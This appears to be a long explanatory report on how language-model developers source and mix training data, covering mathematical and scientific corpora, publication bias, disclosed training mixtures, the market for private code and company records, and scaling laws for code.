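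To test this more broadly, the team had GPT-5.1 compare the four corpora's versions of the same 100 pages. On a scale from 0 to 3, Nemotron-CC-Math scored 2.55 for preserving formulas, against 2.31 for FineMath, 2.28 for OpenWebMath and 1.85 for MegaMath. But it scored lower than FineMath and OpenWebMath for faithfulness to the page, because Phi-4 sometimes condensed or reworded the text. GPT-5.1 also used Lynx's output as its reference, which may favour a pipeline that starts with Lynx.

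The training results are stronger evidence. The team took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained copies of it on 300 billion more tokens each. For each copy, 30% of those tokens, or 90 billion, came from a single mathematical corpus. The table gives scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of passes is 90 billion divided by the size of the corpus in tokens.

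| Corpus | Pages | Tokens | Passes | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath (2023) | 6.3 million | 14.7 billion | 6.1 | 34.2% |
| FineMath-3+ (2025) | 21.4 million | 34 billion | 2.6 | 34.6% |
| MegaMath-Web (2025) | 106.5 million | 263.9 billion | 0.3 | 31.6% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ (2025) | 101.2 million | 133.3 billion | 0.7 | 44.2% |

MegaMath-Web is the largest corpus and did worst, so size doesn't explain the result. The closest comparison is with FineMath, which used the same classifier and cut-off. Nvidia's version beat it by almost ten points, and the main differences were better extraction, Phi-4's cleaning and a larger supply of pages. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

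The mathematics in these corpora is mostly at the level of school and early university. The two largest sites in Nemotron-CC-Math are a mathematics help forum, with 8.4% of the documents, and a homework site, with 5.3%. MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other questions, supplies 1.3%.

*DataOrchestra* (2026) puts the whole of MegaMath, including its web portion, synthetic text and code, at 371 billion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the code came from version 2 of The Stack, from which a small language model selected files useful for mathematics, logic puzzles and scientific computing. Mathematical and code corpora therefore share some text.

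### Fields, languages and years with little coverage

Papers can drop out of a collection before anyone judges their quality, as they did in the SciLaD project. Foppiano and colleagues started from Unpaywall, an index of free-to-read papers, which listed 37.5 million with a PDF link in June 2023. About 6 million of those downloads failed, often because the link was incomplete or led to a web page. Adding papers in other formats brought the collection to 35.3 million before deduplication. Filtering and removing near-duplicates then cut about 20 million English papers to 11 million, with 68.7 billion tokens.

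This process did not include paywalled papers, and a developer who wants them has to license them from publishers. A paper that is free to read may still not be legally open to reuse. Foppiano and colleagues could not identify a licence for 54% of the papers, and found that only about a third were clearly open to reuse.

English made up 77% of the collection, followed by Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, and the training text includes only the English part. Keeping only English would remove about half of the Harvard books. S2ORC is meant to contain only English papers, but Verdi and colleagues found that 8–10% were in other languages.

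In S2ORC, 89% of papers are in science, engineering or medicine, and most of the rest are in the humanities and social sciences. Medicine is the largest field, at 25.6% of all papers, followed by environmental science at 10.4% and biology at 9.0%. ArXiv leans towards physics, mathematics and computer science, so a model trained on arXiv alone would have seen little laboratory biology.

The papers are also recent. Gebhart and Funk estimate that half of the S2ORC text from 2000 to 2025 appeared in the last five years of that period. They left out papers from before 2000, which make up a small part of the collection. The scanned books are mostly much older, since they are out of copyright. Research from the middle and later twentieth century is probably covered least, because much of it is still in copyright and was never published online for free.

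### What a finished paper leaves out

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) notes that the abstracts web crawls keep rarely include experimental conditions, details of the methods used for comparison, or how a method fails, so it uses parsed full papers.

Full papers have gaps too. In *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?* (1963), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work. They present results in a logical order, which is seldom the order of discovery. A proof may open by choosing an odd-looking constant that makes the last line work out. The author probably found the constant by working backwards, but the proof doesn't show this, and it usually leaves out the approaches that failed.

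Code repositories keep more of the history of the work than papers do, since commits record at least some wrong turns. ArXiv stores earlier versions of papers, but these are usually drafts of a completed argument.

Developers have tried to fill the gap with synthetic data. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), a model reconstructed a writing process for each of 1.8 million arXiv papers. Qin and colleagues included a version of Nemotron-CC-Math in which a model had turned pages into dialogues, for example between a teacher and a student, that spell out skipped steps. These methods can supply a missing line of algebra, but they can't recover a failed experiment that the authors never mentioned.

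Scientific papers also leave out laboratory skill. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a team's attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for the team to write a full protocol without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors were unhelpful or did not reply. The team finished only 50 experiments. A model trained on these papers would lack the same details and have no way to get them from the authors.

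### Published results are often wrong or one-sided

Peer review and dataset filters don't guarantee that the contents of scientific corpora are true, even though people often call these corpora "curated". One reason is that journals and researchers favour positive results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared published papers with the trial records that companies had to submit to the US Food and Drug Administration.

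The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials succeeded, when the real figure was 51%. A language model that learned those papers perfectly would make the same mistake, and training it on more papers of the same kind would not correct it.

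Published findings also fail when others repeat them. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats. In the cancer project, the typical effect was 85% smaller the second time. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the first result was false, since conditions differ and chance plays a part, but differences this large and consistent suggest that many original papers overstated their effects. Both projects covered fields with known problems, so the rates may not apply to physics or mathematics.

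Retractions improve a training corpus only if the pipeline that builds it uses them. One of PubMed Central's text-mining collections includes retractions, corrections and expressions of concern. But a retraction notice is usually a separate document, so a corpus can easily contain the original paper with no link to the notice. Gupta removed arXiv papers whose records marked them as withdrawn, which catches only errors that somebody reported.

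Automatic quality scores don't reliably detect repetitive text. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found pages in MegaMath-Pro that repeat a few sentences about online calculators or angles over and over. One of these pages had a mathematics score of 0.9997 out of 1.

### Papers, textbooks and forum answers compared

Textbooks are usually the most reliable of the three, because they cover results that many people have used and taught. They are also the clearest, since they define their terms and work through examples. They contain less new material, and good ones are hard to obtain as open text. *Institutional Books* has many old ones. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) drew 380,292 records from mathematics books and used 364,631 of them for training, far fewer than the 101 million pages in Nemotron-CC-Math.

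Papers are denser and have the newest results, but their reliability depends heavily on the field. Forum answers vary most in correctness, but they can be very clear because they respond to one person's specific confusion. A thread may also include a wrong attempt and the reply that explains the error, which papers almost never do.

None of the three is easy for a machine to check. A program can compare the final answer to a homework problem with a known solution, but it can't confirm the argument behind the answer, and it can't rerun a clinical trial. Formal proof libraries are an exception because contributors write each theorem and proof in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, had more than 200,000 theorems in 2025. That is a lot of verified mathematics but very little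 text for pretraining, and it contains even less explanation than a research paper.

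## What developers put in their training mixtures

A training mixture specifies how much of each data collection a model is trained on, at which stage, and how many times. Few developers publish all of this. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that most makers of open models disclose little more than a total token count. The few fuller disclosures show that a single percentage can leave out a lot about a mixture.

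### Mellum 2, phase by phase

In May 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, published a fairly full account of the training mixture for a 12-billion-parameter model for software work. *Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the three phases of the model's pretraining. The last row of the table below averages the shares across the phases, weighted by the size of each phase.

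| Phase | Tokens | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 trillion | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.79 trillion | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.69 trillion | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| Whole run | 10.65 trillion | 56% | 34% | 10% |

The share of code more than doubled, but the amount fell from about 1.4 trillion tokens in the first phase to 1.0 trillion in the last, because each phase was shorter than the one before. The team put its best data in the last phase, when the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, fell to zero. Kojic and colleagues believe a model is most sensitive to data quality at that point.

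Raw source files supplied 958 billion of the 3.6 trillion code tokens, just over a quarter. That figure counts each file three times, so the distinct text was about 320 billion tokens. The rest of the 3.6 trillion came from web pages that contain code and from synthetic or derived data, such as program summaries, tests, code reviews and translations between programming languages. A developer's figure for "code" can therefore include code written by another model and a great deal of text about code.

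The web category is just as broad. It includes educational PDFs, science exercises, rewritten Wikipedia pages and synthetic encyclopedia articles. The table has no separate category for science, so it doesn't show how much of Mellum 2's training text came from research papers.

JetBrains also varied how it arranged the text within documents. In the first phase, it cut half of all documents at two random points and moved the middle piece to the end, so that the model had to predict the middle from the text on both sides. Completing code in the middle of a file requires the same kind of prediction. JetBrains rearranged only 10% of documents this way in the second phase. In the third, it rearranged half of the source files and no other documents.

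### Counting repeats

Good technical text is scarce, so developers repeat it during training. Kojic and colleagues trained on each dataset at most four times because they found that further passes didn't help.

A mixture is easy to misread when some sources are repeated. If a developer uses 10 billion tokens of textbooks four times, the textbooks take up as much of the training run as 40 billion tokens of web pages used once, but contain a quarter as much distinct text. Droste and colleagues report both the distinct tokens and the total tokens trained on for every source behind Soofi S, a model for German and English that a publicly funded German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. They also list the datasets they considered and left out.

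They also report the planned mixture separately from the tokens the model received. For the first phase, they assembled 23.1 trillion tokens, including repeats, and used about 20 trillion. For the second, they assembled 6.3 trillion and used 6.6 trillion, slightly more than one pass. The planned figures rely on approximate token counts from the datasets' publishers, while the team counted the tokens used exactly.

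The training loss of Soofi S dropped sharply when the second phase began. Droste and colleagues attribute the drop, probably correctly, to the switch to selected data. But the drop doesn't show that the model suddenly became more capable, because the losses before and after the switch were measured on different text, and the learning rate began to fall at the same time.

### The growing share of code

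Code makes up a larger share of general models' training mixtures than it used to. Meta took 4.5% of the training mixture for its first Llama model (2023) from GitHub, while code made up about 17% of the mixture for Llama 3 (2024).

General web pages still made up about three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture in 2025, compared with two fifths of Beam's. Mellum 2's share was 34%, but it's a coding model and a poor guide to general ones. A model's purpose seems to affect the share of web pages at least as much as its date does.

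### What closed developers have to disclose

Leading closed developers don't publish tables like these. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), for example, listed the kinds of training data: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and synthetic data. It gave no amounts, and the list doesn't separate code or scientific papers from other text.

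Two laws now require some disclosure. One of them, the EU AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers report the main types of source, including large public datasets, licensed data and crawled websites. They also report the total amount of text by choosing one of three broad ranges. Mellum 2 and Soofi S would both fall into the highest range, "more than 10 trillion tokens", although one used two and a half times as many tokens as the other.

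California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. Developers must state whether they bought or licensed any of the data and whether they used synthetic data, and they may give the number of data points as a range. Neither law requires them to disclose each source's share of the mixture, how many times they repeated it or at what stage of training they used it. A summary that met only the minimum would not show whether a model's programming skill came from public code, purchased code or synthetic exercises.

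GitHub changed its terms in March 2026 so that it could train on individual users' interactions with its assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a blog post on the trade in code, GitHub said at the time that it doesn't train on private repository content "at rest". That rules out training on stored private code, but apparently not on private code that passes through Copilot while someone works.

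### The market for private records of work

Since developers can't crawl private code, some have started to buy it. On 2 June 2026, 404 Media's *Google Is Quietly Buying Code From Play Store Developers to Train AI* published an email in which Google invited some Android app makers to join a confidential pilot. Google offered to pay for the code of current apps and abandoned prototypes. The app makers would keep their rights and could sell the same code to others. The email did not mention AI, but it linked to a page about partnerships to improve Google's AI products.

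Some of the private code Google buys may serve to measure models. Google's email said that real-world code had been useful for many things, among them "developing coding evals and benchmarks". Private code makes good test material because it's unlikely to be in anyone's training data. The email therefore supports a weaker conclusion than 404 Media's inference that Google could not build a good enough coding model from public material.

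Failed startups are another source. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises the magazine's account of the trade. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, received roughly $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages. The broker, SimpleClosure, which winds down failed companies, began selling their data in April and had handled more than 150 such deals by October. Its chief executive said 47% of the company's deals include code or data.

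Buyers offer more for larger collections. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover. Warmly's founder refused. The article also reports that Protege, a firm that helps companies sell data, had handled at least $100 million of deals so far in 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

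Brokers also make offers to companies that are still operating. WIRED reviewed pitches that offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for emails, documents, chat messages and support tickets, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers wrote that public data was exhausted and that AI labs had spent more than $45 billion on private data. They have a financial interest in both claims, and the first is too strong, at least for code, given how much The Stack grew in July.

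### Google and the Spirit Airlines archive

In the best-documented sale, Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' emails, chats and documents in August 2026 with a bid of $10 million. The airline had shut down in May. Bomey (2026) reports in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Google plans to use the material to improve its AI models.

Early reports put the archive at 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. SmarterArticles cites much higher figures from a November court filing: about 1.9 billion internal emails, 664 million Teams items, 91 million stored files and roughly 30 million lines of code. The code is a small part of the archive. At typical line lengths, it comes to perhaps half a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the training set of The Stack v3. This suggests that Google did not want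 the archive mainly for its code.

The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised it. Google then agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also accepted a process for removing identifying details, agreed to have an independent assessor review the result, and promised not to try to identify anyone. A judge approved the sale on 17 November, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*.

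Such terms may not be enough in Washington State, where lawmakers are promoting a bill that would stop employers from selling workers' data for AI training even after removing identifying details (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

### Why buyers want to see the work being done

A company's internal records can supply some of the reasoning that finished code and public commits leave out. 财联社 gives the example of a support ticket from an employee who can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss possible causes in the company chat, an email records the solution, and a commit contains the change to the code. Together, these records connect a vague complaint to a diagnosis and a repair.

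Turing, a company that supplies AI training data, has a programme to buy defunct startups' complete repositories along with their design documents, testing logs and internal wikis. It argues that existing datasets miss "the texture of real work", SmarterArticles reports. A developer would want this kind of material for training an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, because an agent has to decide what to check first and what to do when the first guess is wrong.

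Volume matters less when buying company records than when crawling the web. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which buys these records to build practice environments for agents, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history could be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the chat history had enough variety and depth.

Some buyers also want noisy data. In a Forbes extract included in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*, Ali Ansari said that labs need the noise of real workplaces to test models accurately. His company, micro1, sells AI labs a simulated company for agents to practise in. This is nearly the opposite of the usual idea of quality, since most pipelines for public text are built to remove noise.

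The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Newsroom America reports that, as the magazine observed, no company has released a test comparing real workplace data with the alternatives. A high price shows that a buyer expects the data to help, and the labs may well have private results, but outsiders can't tell whether a real archive is more useful than a simulated one, or by how much.

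Removing personal details could also make the records less valuable. A thread in which a junior engineer questions a senior one is harder to follow once names and roles are removed. The Spirit agreement excludes safety and disciplinary records, which are probably where an airline describes its mistakes most carefully.

### How industrial code differs from public code

*CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) gives a rare view of what such purchases contain. It describes a dataset of 4,687 private repositories from working companies, with 1.03 billion lines of code. Fermatix AI, the company behind the dataset, licenses it to customers and pays the contributing companies a royalty per line, so it has an interest in showing that industrial code is different and useful.

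The code in CIDR is mostly for websites and business applications. PHP makes up 40.5% of the lines, JavaScript 27.9% and Python only 3.5%, and there is almost no Rust. Savenkov criticises public datasets for leaning towards Python, JavaScript and PHP, but CIDR leans even more heavily towards JavaScript and PHP.

Many of the repositories lack things that a reader might expect of professional software:

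- 73.7% have no automated tests.
- 49.2% have no README, the file that introduces a project, or only a trivial one.
- In the median repository, fewer than 4% of functions have a comment that documents them.

However, 52.9% contain a tool for recording how the software behaves while it runs, and 39.5% link their commits to an issue tracker. These companies wrote the software to run it and had little reason to explain it to people outside the company.

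It is uncertain how far this differs from public code, because Savenkov compares CIDR with popular open-source projects only in general terms, without matching measurements. Public collections also consist largely of small, little-used repositories, which may lack tests and documentation just as often. CIDR isn't a random sample of industry code either, since reviewers rejected 41% of the repositories submitted in the first campaign, and their criteria excluded any code they judged to be below the standard of a mid-level professional.

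Automatically generated files make up 18.3% of the dataset's lines in the latest count, but 3.3% in the July 2026 count. The repositories added in between contain too little code to explain the difference, so the counting method probably changed. This matters to buyers because generated files add lines but little that a programmer thought about.

During training, a developer can automatically check a model's change to a program only if there are tests to run, and about three quarters of these repositories would need new tests first. The repositories without tests may still be useful for next-token prediction, which doesn't require them.

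### A small trial with industrial code

Savenkov also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open coding model with 3 billion parameters, on about 300 million tokens from CIDR. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. Savenkov measured how well the model predicted code from 52 repositories it had not been trained on. The table gives perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices per token, so lower is better.

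| Language | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 2.57 | 2.36 | −8.4% |
| PHP | 2.12 | 2.01 | −5.3% |
| JavaScript | 2.00 | 2.05 | +2.4% |
| Python | 2.24 | 2.33 | +4.2% |

Prediction improved in TypeScript and PHP but got slightly worse in JavaScript, even though JavaScript was the second most common language in the training data. Savenkov suggests the model was already so good at JavaScript that it had little room to improve.

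Scores fell on all five sets of short programming problems, in which the model writes a function from a description. The share of TypeScript problems solved fell from 54.1% to 40.9%, the only statistically significant drop. Savenkov offers two untested explanations. One is that the software that removes names and secrets alters comments and quoted text, which contain most of the ordinary language in code. The other is that the training included no general data to keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

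The trial can't show whether industrial code is better than public code, because Savenkov didn't train a second copy on the same amount of public PHP, JavaScript and TypeScript. Any extra code in those languages might have produced the same gains. The unseen repositories also came from CIDR, so the result may not carry over to other companies. Savenkov acknowledges both problems and calls the missing comparison the most important follow-up. It would take little compute, because the model is small and the original run took about 93 hours on one graphics card.

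### Paying for research papers

Publishers sell access to papers that no crawler can legally collect. In October 2026, six of them, including Sage and the BMJ group, agreed to share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI firms access to non-public data. That is more papers than S2ORC has in full text, although the two collections may overlap. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reports that Redpine will pay publishers and authors each time it uses a paper.

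Letting AI agents access papers is different from giving permission to train on them. In retrieval, software finds a relevant paper and adds passages from it to the model's input while the model works on a question, without changing the model's parameters. The supplier can count and pay for each use, and can stop offering a paper after a retraction. Training changes the parameters, and afterwards nobody can count how often a particular paper contributed to an answer or cleanly remove it.

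Payment per use therefore suits retrieval much better than training, and such a deal shouldn't be counted as adding 20 million papers to a training corpus. It could still make a model more useful for research. The answer to a doctor's question about a rare side effect may depend on one table in one paper, and a model that can retrieve the paper doesn't need to have memorised the table.

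## How code differs statistically from prose, and how much of it a model needs

After gathering enough code, a developer still has to choose how large a model to train and for how long. The best choice depends partly on how predictable the text is, and code is much more predictable than prose.

### Why the next token in a program is easy to guess

Before large language models existed, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) set out to show in *On the Naturalness of Software* that ordinary programs are repetitive enough to model with the statistical methods then common for English. They used an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in its training text. After `for (i=0; i<10`, for example, a Java programmer almost always writes `; i++) {`.

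*On the Naturalness of Software* measured loss in bits per token. On English, the loss fell to just under 8 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 250 equally likely tokens. On some Java projects, it fell below 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four.

Java code may be predictable partly because of its strict grammar, which requires a closing bracket for every opening one. But models also learn patterns particular to a project. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project, it predicted unseen code from that project better than code from other projects. All the projects use the same grammar, so the model must also have learned the project's own names and habits.

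Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tested the grammar explanation more directly. All five programming languages they tried were more predictable than English. When they removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and the equivalent function words from the English, the gap grew. When they gave a neural network the full grammatical structure of Java and English passages, Java's typical advantage in predictability shrank from about 3.4 bits per token to 0.9.

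They suspect that programmers deliberately stick to familiar forms because unusual code is hard to read. They could not test this motive, but other writing that has to be precise shows a similar pattern. US federal law and cooking recipes came within about 1.1 bits of Java.

Code is also repetitive over short distances. A programmer may invent a name such as `unpaidInvoices` and use it throughout a file. Giving the n-gram model a memory of recent tokens reduced its error on Java by more than one bit but didn't help with English. Researchers still use n-gram models for such comparisons. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses them to compare code written by people with code written by AI.

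### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to plan a large one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, proposed the most common form:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

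Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and ^ means "to the power of". *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. For prose, the usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter at any budget.

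Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted the formula to code. They trained 117 models, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2 to 128 billion tokens of filtered code from GitHub. They then measured each model's loss on 6.3 million tokens of a company's private code and obtained:

*L* = 0.2193 + 534.374/*N*^0.4853 + 76.0743/*D*^0.2983

*D* has the smaller exponent, so extra data reduces the loss slowly. Doubling the model's size cuts the size term by 29%, but doubling the data cuts the data term by only 19%.

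### One budget spent in three ways

Luo and colleagues then trained three more models, each with a larger budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ operations. In the table, each predicted loss is the sum of the floor, the size term and the data term.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.0093 | 0.0371 | 0.2657 | 0.2568 |
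| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.0154 | 0.0276 | 0.2623 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.0199 | 0.0237 | 0.2629 | 0.2585 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the data term is four times as large as the size term, so the model has too little text for its size. Raising the ratio to 150 adds 0.0061 to the size term but takes 0.0095 off the data term, which lowers their sum by 0.0034. Raising it further to 424 adds 0.0045 to the size term and takes only 0.0039 off the data term, so the sum rises by 0.0006.

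The predicted loss is lowest where *a* times the size term equals *b* times the data term, because a little more computation then lowers the loss equally whether it is used for a larger model or more data. At this budget, the best ratio is about 190 tokens per parameter, though the predicted loss is almost the same at 150. The best ratio rises by a factor of about 1.7 for every tenfold increase in computation.

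Going from 20 to 150 improves the predicted loss by only 0.003. But according to the formula, a model with a well-chosen ratio could match the first model's predicted loss with about a third less computation. It would also be much smaller, and therefore cheaper to run.

### How firm the figure of 150 is

The three runs support a ratio well above 20, but they don't establish 150 as the best one. The formula predicted that a ratio of 424 would do better than 20, but 424 did worse. A parabola through the three measured losses, plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, has its lowest point near 80. Each ratio also had only one run, so chance may have affected the results.

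Luo and colleagues prefer Farseer, a more flexible formula with nine fitted numbers instead of five. Its prediction for the middle run was off by 0.1%, compared with 3.4% for the simpler formula, but it also ranked 424 ahead of 20. Farseer's floor is zero, which they take as a sign that improvement may have no limit. That is implausible for unseen code, because a programmer's choice of names is partly arbitrary.

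The best ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain for prose. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for one large compute budget, DeepMind's estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 billion parameters (about 60 tokens per parameter) to 73 billion (about 18), depending on the prose dataset and the fitting method.

Studies of code also disagree about how the best split between model size and amount of text changes as budgets grow. DeepMind checked GitHub code and found almost the same pattern as for prose. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 small models on each of six datasets, one of which was entirely code, and fitted two versions of the formula. The table shows how much the best model size and amount of text increase when the budget grows tenfold.

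| Fit | Model size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule for prose | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, code | × 3.4 | × 3.0 |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues, code, standard formula | × 2.8 | × 3.5 |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues, code, their own formula | × 3.2 | × 3.1 |
| Luo and colleagues, code, standard formula | × 2.4 | × 4.2 |

Only the last fit differs greatly from the rule for prose. It deserves more weight than the two from Brandfonbrener and colleagues because it rests on much larger training runs, but one study with one code corpus isn't enough to settle whether code follows a very different rule.

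The 4.9 trillion tokens in the training set of The Stack v3 are the right amount for a model with just under 10 billion parameters according to the formula from Luo and colleagues, but would be enough for one with 245 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. The first figure is only a rough guide, because it involves a budget about 50 times larger than any the study tested. Luo and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good code helps explain why specialised coding models tend to be small, though they note that small models are also faster, which matters for code completion.

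### Mixing prose into the code

If code is scarce, prose might make up for some of the shortage. Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with 30% prose and again with 70% prose, and still measured the loss only on code.

In the fitted curves, some prose helps very small models. At 32 million parameters, the mixture with 30% prose does better than pure code until the model has nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. With 70% prose, the advantage ends much sooner. At 940 million parameters, pure code is better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. Luo and colleagues suggest that prose gives a small model useful variety when it has little code to learn from, but becomes a distraction once the model has enough code.

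The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The smallest models in the study had 200 million parameters, and the clearest benefits come from extending the curves below that size. The harm appears within the tested range, even though the comparison favours the mixtures because it matches runs by code tokens alone. A run with 30% prose therefore trains on 43% more text than its pure-code counterpart.

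Similarly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that as models trained on web prose got better at predicting prose, their predictions of code improved less and less. Prose is therefore a poor substitute for code in training a model to reduce its loss on code. These measurements don't show how training on prose affects other skills, such as understanding a request written in English.

### Differences between programming languages

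In another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, each on one of seven programming languages. The models had up to 3.1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 64 billion tokens. The fitted floor on loss was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. The more predictable languages generally require programmers to state what kind of value each variable holds, which leaves fewer possibilities for the code that follows.

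They also tested whether a second language is more useful than a second pass over the first. One model trained twice on 64 billion tokens of one language, and another trained once on those tokens and 64 billion tokens of a different language. Adding a second language generally improved results for six of the seven languages, but made them slightly worse for Python unless the second language was Java.

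The largest gain came from pairing Java with C#, which cut the reported loss by about 20%. The size is uncertain because the paper gives two different starting values for Java, 0.903 and 0.794. Still, a developer running out of code in one language should probably try adding code from a closely related language before repeating the same files.

### Whether repetition explains the need for data

Luo and colleagues attribute the high ratio to repetition. They argue that a model learns the grammar and common idioms early, and that most new code teaches it little after that. They had already removed duplicate files, so by repetition they mean recurring patterns rather than copied files. This explanation fits the finding by Tu and colleagues that fewer than 4% of Python files mainly implement an algorithm or a core data structure. But Luo and colleagues never varied the amount of repetition, so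 their runs don't test the explanation.

In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated artificial text from grammars of increasing complexity and measured how far gzip, a standard compression program, could shrink it. The more repetitive the text, the more the best split of training compute favoured larger models over more data. Since code compresses better than prose, Pandey predicted that code would need larger models than the usual scaling rule suggests.

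This experiment has serious weaknesses. No model was trained on more than 100 million tokens, and four of the five published fits put the minimum loss below zero, which is impossible. The experiment still shows that the link between repetition and data can't be assumed.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of programming languages is weak evidence for or against repetition. They conclude that Rust, which is fairly predictable, needs less data than Python, which is the least predictable, and this would count against repetition. But they infer it from Python's larger data exponent. In the standard formula, a larger data exponent makes the data term shrink faster, which tends to shift the best split towards a larger model. The high ratio that Luo and colleagues found comes from a small data exponent.

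Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a mixture that was about 20% code, then measured the loss on the correct answers to coding problems and to factual questions. Every set of coding problems favoured smaller models and more data than the standard optimum, and every set of factual questions favoured larger models. Some of this difference came from the mixture, since a larger share of code raised the best model size for code. But a gap remained when they compared equal shares of code and factual text.

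One hypothesis is that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them. A model can't work out a person's date of birth from a general rule, but it can apply one rule about loops to millions of programs. A high ratio of tokens to parameters might therefore mean that code needs relatively few parameters, rather than an unusual amount of text.

This explanation is at least as plausible as repetition and also accounts for the results on factual questions, but nobody has tested it directly either. A useful experiment would remove routine code from a corpus in stages and refit the formula each time. If repetition is the cause, the best ratio should fall.

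### Lower loss and working programs

A lower loss on code than on prose doesn't mean that a model is better at code. Using the same vocabulary for every dataset, Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated a loss floor of 0.85 for code, 1.32 for a mathematical and scientific collection and 2.17 for web prose. Luo and colleagues' estimate for code was much lower, at 0.22, because the two studies used different test code and methods. Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same test text and in the same way.

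The loss also penalises some harmless differences. If a programmer called a variable `total` and the model gave `sum` a higher probability, the loss goes up, though either name would work. But if the model gives `<=` a slightly higher probability than `<` where the program needs `<`, the average loss hardly changes, though the resulting program may process one item too many.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how far the two measures can diverge. They placed programs next to their translations into other programming languages during training, which lowered the loss on translation. In a separate test of writing short programs, the share of problems their 7-billion-parameter model solved rose from 15% to 32% in Java but fell from 34% to 26% in Python.

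The models in these studies were also small. Most had at most a few billion parameters. The studies provide good evidence about how to reduce loss at that size, but testing whether the same choices make a model better at programming requires running the programs it writes.

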